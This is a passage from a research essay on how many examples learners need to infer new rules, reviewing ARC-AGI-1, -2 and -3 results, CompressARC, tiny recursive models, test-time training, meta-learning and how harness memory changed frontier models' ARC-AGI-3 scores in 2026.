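With a limit of two minutes per puzzle, FairlySymbolic solved 184 of the 400 training puzzles. It still solved 107 when the researchers replaced its evolutionary search with randomly generated programs. Much of its ability therefore comes from the 55 types of action that they wrote into the language.

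CompressARC, the system in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, keeps the preference for short descriptions but uses a neural network instead of a program. A finished puzzle with the right answer should be easier to compress than one with a wrong answer, because the right answer follows the same rule as the examples. The network starts from random weights and trains on a single puzzle to find a compact description that reproduces the examples and fills in the missing grid. According to ARC Prize, which runs the contest, a network with 76,000 parameters solved 20% of the original ARC's evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each.

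One network learns a rule from a handful of examples with no earlier training. It solves only one puzzle in five, and its design has to supply everything the examples leave out. Still, it shows that gradient training does not always need thousands of examples per rule.

### Small networks and a thousand puzzles

Other researchers train one network, again from random weights, on all of the roughly one thousand available ARC puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples of it, whereas GenRAVEN's networks trained on 35 rules with at least 400 examples of each.

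Baxter's model of related tasks suggests why this might work. In the invented example given earlier, raising the number of tasks from 35 to 1,000 would cut the examples needed per task by a factor of about 15.

Two of these networks are built on the assumption that a solver should work on its answer repeatedly. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has one module that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) simplifies this to a single network of about seven million parameters, which keeps a current answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the answer and the notes themselves, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times. Because it uses the same weights each time, it can do a lot of computation without having many parameters to overfit.

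Vakde's transformer, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, does not use recursion. It trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and solved 44% of the original ARC's public evaluation puzzles, about the same as TRM and more than HRM. Vakde concludes that researchers have credited recursion with gains it may not have caused. He also objects to calling TRM a seven-million-parameter model, because TRM also trains more than 100 million numbers that describe individual puzzles.

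| System | What it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairlySymbolic | Nothing (program search) | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| AlexNot | Nothing (program search) | – | 13.3% |
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | 4% |
| TRM | About 1,000 puzzles | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | About 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | 400 puzzles | 60.4% | – |

*Solving ARC with a Vision Transformer* (2025) describes the model in the last row, which has 18 million parameters and treats each puzzle as turning one picture into another. The ARC-AGI-2 scores for CompressARC and TRM come from ARC Prize.

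Vakde also removed parts of the transformer to see which assumptions mattered. Language models usually number their input positions in a single line, which would put a cell in a 30-column grid about 30 places away from the cell directly below it. Vakde's model uses three coordinates for position, and switching to one lowered the score from 44% to 24%. The model also has a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, where it can store that puzzle's rule, and shares all its other weights between puzzles. Removing these lists also lowered the score to 24%. In Baxter's terms, the lists separate what belongs to one task from what all tasks share.

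### Do altered copies and test puzzles count as extra data?

These networks rely on augmentation, or training on altered copies of the examples. For ARC, the copies usually have their colours swapped or their grids rotated or reflected. If black stays fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, and a square grid has eight orientations, so one puzzle has up to 2.9 million versions.

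Recoloured copies of the training examples contain no new observations, but making them adds the assumption that a rule is still a valid rule when red becomes blue. A designer could build in the same assumption with a network that treats all colours alike. Augmentation is therefore better counted as an inductive bias than as data, which is why Vakde dislikes it and hopes to remove it.

An assumption built into a model can be wrong. For example, exchanging the shape codes in a GenRAVEN matrix preserves "constant shape" and "shape XOR" but breaks "shape increases by one". Reordering the three rows preserves all 40 rules. It would turn 400 matrices per rule into 2,400, an untested size between the one at which the networks failed and the one at which they learned. The experiment would be easy to run, and if the networks succeeded, part of their need for data would come from lacking a built-in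 assumption that row order doesn't matter.

The other disputed practice is training on the test puzzles. Every ARC puzzle comes with a few solved pairs, and a network that keeps a list of numbers for each puzzle can only learn those numbers by training on that puzzle's pairs. Some critics called this training on the test. Vakde replies that the answers stay hidden and that any solver, human or machine, receives the same pairs. That reply is sound, though the pairs still count as examples. An earlier version of the network, in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, also learned to predict the input grids, which people also see.

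A better objection is that the network trains on all the test puzzles at once. A person working on one puzzle has not studied the examples from hundreds of later ones, and Vakde accepts this objection. Training separately on each puzzle lowered the score to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. But this also removed the training puzzles, so the drop doesn't measure the benefit of the other test puzzles alone. A cleaner test would train the network on the training puzzles, then let it adapt to each test puzzle separately.

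### The objection that the designers did the learning

If a hand-built assumption lets a system learn from three examples, the designers had arguably already done the learning and written down the result. Vakde takes this view and calls built-in biases "anti-bitter lesson tricks", after the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-coded knowledge.

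FairlySymbolic provides the best evidence for the objection. Its designers used ConceptARC to find out what the language lacked, then added operations to fill the gaps. The share of ConceptARC test inputs it solved rose from 36.9% to 99.4%. The number of puzzles it solved rose from 73 to 110 out of 400 on the original ARC's evaluation set, but stayed at three out of 120 on the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. The new operations helped on similar puzzles but not on harder ones. A full count of FairlySymbolic's examples would have to include the 160 ConceptARC puzzles that its designers studied.

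Every learner needs a bias, as the counting argument by Ebtekar and colleagues shows, so the choice is only between better and worse ones. Vakde's transformer has one in its three-coordinate position code, which is a human idea about grids and accounts for 20 of its 44 points. People may also start with such assumptions. Favole and colleagues base their language on psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, which holds that infants have early systems for objects, actions, number and space.

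I think these points settle different questions. When designers have extended a language until it covers a particular test, its success is weak evidence of how many examples a general learner needs. But an assumption such as "grids have rows and columns" is short and applies to every puzzle, and it's hard to see why a network should have to discover it. Case and Danger offer some support for this distinction, since a version of AlexNot for another field rediscovered known differential equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy measurements. Compression and search evidently apply well beyond ARC, even if the pattern-matchers for coloured grids do not.

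### Choosing an assumption from the failure

Before changing a network, researchers should check that the network is at fault. If the same weights score much higher with a different sampler, as DiT-S/1's did on GenRAVEN, the network has at least partly learned the rule, and a new architecture would solve the wrong problem. Researchers should then check for copying at several points during training by comparing the outputs with the training set and with a control set the network has never seen. They can then use the kind of error the network makes to decide what to try.

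| Failure | Assumption to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its training examples before it obeys the rule | Alterations that preserve the rule, or a curriculum from loose rules to strict ones | The designer must already know something about the rules |
| Handles rules about pairs of values but not rules that tie many together | Units that gather and multiply values from all positions | Little benefit for other rules |
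| Applies a known rule only to familiar objects | Separate storage for roles and fillers | No access to order or quantity |
| Cannot move a known relation to a new attribute | One relation module for all attributes | Requires cleanly separated attributes |
| Finds no program that fits the examples | New operations, or another way of dividing the grid into objects | A larger search and more accidental fits |
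| Fits the examples but fails on the test input | A stronger preference for short programs | Long rules become harder to learn |

Some failures don't require a new assumption. A network that neither copies its training examples nor follows the rule may just need longer training, as the parity runs with 65,536 images probably did.

Researchers should add one assumption at a time and train the old and new versions of the model on training sets of several sizes. They can then measure how many fewer examples the new version needs to reach the same score. They should also include some rules that the designers did not look at while choosing the assumption, and report the reduction for those rules separately.

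## Pre-training and learning from examples in the input

A designer can build an assumption into a network, such as that grids have rows and columns, so the network doesn't have to learn it. A pre-trained network instead learns such assumptions from other data, because pre-training makes it favour the patterns that were common in that data. Examples of a new rule then only have to distinguish it from the other rules that the network already treats as likely.

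Earlier training can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. An ideal learner that starts at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against "constant shape" needs 179 rows before it favours the rule by 20 to 1, since each row multiplies the odds by 49. If the learner had absorbed from earlier training that the rule governs one in every 1,000 puzzles, it would start at about 1,000 to 1 against and need only three rows, which multiply the odds by 49³, or about 118,000.

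Pre-training can also lead models to favor the wrong rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays of two language models playing unfamiliar puzzle games. The models repeatedly mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves following those games' rules.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a rule from examples in the input, without changing the model's weights. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of text, and a lot of text contains small tasks, such as a vocabulary list or a column of sums. The model predicts the next entry better if it can work out what the earlier entries have in common. A perfect predictor, given some examples and a new input, would calculate

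p(answer | input, examples) = Σ p(answer | input, rule) × p(rule | examples)

where the sum runs over all the rules it considers possible. Pre-training determines which rules are in the sum and how probable each one is at the start, and the examples in the prompt adjust those probabilities. A real network only approximates this.

The variety of the pre-training matters as well as its amount. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict a value of a linear function from several numerical examples in the input. When the training set contained few different functions, the networks behaved as if no others existed and failed on new ones. Above a certain number of functions, they switched to a general method that also worked on functions outside the training set.

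When GPT-2 completes a panel in GenRAVEN, it does in-context learning on a small scale. The two finished rows are the examples in the input, and training on the matrices is the pre-training. Those matrices covered only 35 rules, which may be why GPT-2 no longer outperformed the diffusion models when the puzzle followed a rule left out of training.

### Training a network to learn from 14 examples

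Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) compared people with a network trained this way.

Twenty-five people first saw 14 phrases in an invented language, each with its meaning. Some words stood for coloured circles, such as "dax" for a red circle. Others were instructions, such as "fep", which meant showing the preceding circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. Participants then translated ten new phrases. Their answers exactly matched the intended grammar 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples.

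Lake and Baroni then trained a transformer on 100,000 episodes, starting from random weights. Each episode had its own invented grammar, with a set of example phrases in the input and new phrases to translate. Because the words changed meaning between episodes, memorising translations didn't help, and the network had to work out each grammar from its examples. After training, they froze the weights and gave the network the same test that people had taken. Its answers matched the intended grammar 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on the longer answers.

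These scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes among the answers the network trained on. On two standard tests of language-like rules, the network made errors less than 1% of the time when a new word appeared in a familiar kind of phrase, but it got everything wrong when the test required longer outputs or more deeply nested sentences than those in training.

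The network needed 14 examples to learn the new grammar, the same number as people, but it had first practised on 100,000 other grammars, which would be 1.4 million examples at 14 per grammar. The participants had no practice with invented grammars of this kind, although they had a lifetime of experience with a real language.

### Updating the weights during the test

A pre-trained model can also continue training on the puzzle it has to solve. If the puzzle has three example pairs, the model can train to produce each pair's output from its input and the other two pairs. Altered copies of the grids provide many more training examples. After some training steps, the model answers the real test input and then discards the changes made by this training.

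CompressARC also trains on a single puzzle, but starts from random weights. A pre-trained network should need much less adjustment, because its weights already encode things like symmetry and counting.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method, test-time training, led to the jump in scores in 2024, when it reached 53.5% on the private test set of the original ARC. The 2025 winner, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combined it with synthetic puzzles in a model with four billion parameters.

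Pre-training on its own had achieved much less. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that, as of March 2026, the latest language models still did poorly on the original ARC when they answered without reasoning or adapting at test time. A good list of likely rules evidently helps little unless the model also uses some computation to search it.

### ARC-AGI-2 from 24% to 91%

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the original puzzles but makes the rules more complex. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with about 30 for an original puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best system in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal gives the exact score as 24.03%.

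ARC Prize released the 2026 results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private leaderboard, and three other teams passed 85%. All the winning systems are open source and can run offline. These scores are well above the 60% that *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives as the average accuracy of individual people. According to the same paper, the often-quoted human score of 100% only means that at least one person solved each puzzle.

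Part of the gain may come from better training data. Early synthetic puzzle sets contained new instances of the 400 known training rules, which help a model apply those rules but don't introduce others. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes a newer set with 12,000 rules and 547,158 input-output pairs. Its generator checks that each rule behaves differently from the others and that the examples in each puzzle are enough to determine the rule.

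That is about 46 pairs per rule. The smallest GenRAVEN training set had 400 matrices for each of only 35 rules, so the newer set has more rules and fewer examples of each, an approach that Baxter's model of related tasks supports. The newer set differs from the test in output size, though. Its outputs have a median of 19% as many cells as their inputs, while in ARC-AGI-2 the median output is the same size as its input.

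### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The third edition of ARC, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but receives no instructions or stated goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The player has to produce examples by acting and seeing how the game responds, and then learn from them.

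The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency or RHAE, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that first-time human players needed. Each level scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline. A model that takes 20 actions on a level with a baseline of ten gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the total. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score.

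Squaring makes the measure strict. A model that completes all five levels but always takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%.

At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best of ten first-time players as the human baseline, according to the news site The Decoder. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* uses the upper median among people who completed a level, for example the third-best of five. The human data come from 458 participants, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The average person still scores well below 100%, because people score nothing on levels they fail and slow players lose a lot from the squaring. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the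 public games.

RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time, or simulate thousands of moves in a program, without losing points. In this respect, RHAE resembles counting distinct examples rather than how many times they are presented. But it also counts the actions a player needs to reach the goal after fully understanding the rules, so it isn't a pure measure of sample complexity.

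### From 0.51% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize tests models on 55 semi-private games, which developers can't see in advance. Its standard software gives every model the same simple interface. It has also tested some models with a provider adapter, software that lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

| 2026 | Model | Standard software | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
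| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By 4 December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By 4 December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for March and July come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), those for September from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% score on 18 November, before the contest results came out.

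News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects that only Astra used the adapter. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% without the adapter, still an eightfold improvement in about two months.

With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize.

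### Why memory changes the score so much

A harness is the software around a model. It determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had played so badly and found two causes in the official harness.

After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model gradually lost the record of its early moves.

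In a game, the examples are past moves and their results. A model that can no longer see them has fewer examples to learn from, no matter how many actions it has taken. A person who forgot all their theories about the game after each key press would also do badly.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much output. The effect was stronger for Astra, which scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The best one cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

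Other harnesses go beyond memory and organise how the model looks for rules. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the model writes a program that simulates the game and makes a prediction with every batch of actions, so that each batch tests the program. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, the model also writes the game's mechanics as a program. Schema checks the program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to plan moves.

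| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Kept reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* | 85.1% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

All four rows use the same weights, so the model could do far more than its official score indicated. Schema's score is somewhat inflated because Schema reran the games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

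The last two rows also used public games, which are easier than the private ones and which harness designers can study. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness researchers had built while working with a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. ARC Prize therefore keeps such systems off its official leaderboard. The provider adapter raises less concern because it only manages memory and contains no strategy for the games.

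### How one open system finds a rule

Frieder built agents for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 on an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that ran without internet access. The two versions work differently because ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with examples and ARC-AGI-3 games don't.

For ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on the same puzzle in separate workspaces. Each writes a program to turn the example inputs into the outputs, then runs it to check. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, and in each pair one of several grey blocks turns red. An agent might first write a program that recolours the top block. The program gets two outputs right and the third wrong, so the agent tries recolouring the largest block, which fits all three.

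Another agent might choose the tallest block, which could also fit all three examples. A program that fits the examples can still be wrong, as happened with FairlySymbolic, and agents that work separately are less likely to make the same mistake. A refiner agent then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers. This system reached the 87.22% mentioned earlier on the public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors.

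For ARC-AGI-3, each agent proposes a rule, such as "this key moves the blue square up", and tests it with a short batch of actions. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts to files, keeping a separate record of each. When the conversation exceeds the model's input limit, a new one starts and the agent reads the files. This version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours.

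The record of rejected rules is useful because a language model can easily propose the same plausible rule again. The record also saves actions, which RHAE counts.

The model's weights did not change during the games. It learned only through its input and files, so the examples only had to select among rules it could already express. Before the test, however, Frieder used reinforcement learning on recorded runs to adjust the weights for one submission in each contest, which provided some practice with this type of problem. Frieder credits the scores to many complementary choices, not to any single component.

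Testing a rule is harder for language models than proposing one. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) follows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in dividing the process into proposing a rule, working out what it predicts, and checking the predictions. According to its subtitle, the language model in the study "States the Rules but Skips the Test". *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that its agent could build useful programs that model the games but was unreliable at comparing alternatives.

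In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, but the model had not tested its hypothesis and kept acting on it, finishing with a score of 2.04%.

### Has the gap closed?

These results may mean that pre-trained models now learn new rules from as few examples as people do. Each private ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with a few examples, and the best systems solve more of these puzzles than the average person does. ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence, because its designers made every game by hand and checked that the games differed from existing video games and from one another. They also designed the private games to be unlike the public ones. Astra still learned the private games in fewer actions than most of the people tested.

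On this reading, it would be unfair to count pre-training against the models, since people also arrive with decades of experience. Pre-training is also shared across tasks. In Baxter's formula, the shared part divided by the number of tasks, *b*/*n*, shrinks towards zero as the same model learns thousands of new rules.

Alternatively, models may need few examples in a puzzle because they have already trained on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two editions of ARC. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. With so many training puzzles, any test puzzle is similar to one of them, so the model has little left to learn during the test.

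The paper offers one piece of direct evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in a model's training. In a test of Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour codes that ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the codes. This can't show how many of the model's answers depended on having seen such puzzles.

People and models also differ in how much experience they have. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 170,000 hours and would have heard about 1.5 billion words if people had talked to them at 150 words a minute throughout. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 7,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out what people learn from seeing and handling things, which is probably more relevant to grids and shapes than words are, but it still makes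 it hard to argue that the two kinds of pre-training are equal in size.

The second reading fits ARC-AGI-2 better, because the puzzles have a fixed format, a program can check solutions, and thousands of synthetic rules are available. The case is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize warns that developers could train on many imitation games, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so with Astra, and little is publicly known about its training. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), whose 1999 study of infants came up earlier, welcomes the fact that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the games, but stresses that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust this ability is.

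On these tests, leading models can now learn a new grid rule from as few examples as people need, but they still use vastly more examples than people over the whole learning process. Vakde counts the whole process. When judging data efficiency in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he excludes language models and any method that uses large amounts of synthetic data, and on that basis he considers even the original ARC unsolved.

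### What the results leave open about training from scratch

The leading ARC systems are a poor guide to the networks in GenRAVEN because those systems learn by writing and testing programs or by updating weights that already hold a great deal of knowledge. A diffusion model that starts from random weights can do neither, and it can begin copying its training matrices before it learns the rule.

Models trained from scratch have also improved. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, far above the 7% and 8% of the small networks described earlier, but does not say how many puzzles it trained on. A model trained from scratch starts from random weights but can still see a vast number of synthetic examples, as Lake and Baroni's network also illustrates.

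The ARC scores also can't show how much pre-training contributed, because the systems differ in size, tools, memory and computing time. To isolate its effect, researchers could train the same GPT-2 model on GenRAVEN from random weights and after pre-training on other material, using 4, 40, 400 and 4,000 matrices per rule. They could pre-train one version on ordinary text and another on puzzles with different relations. If only the puzzles helped, the benefit would come from knowing about panels and rows. If text helped too, that would suggest that something more general carries over.
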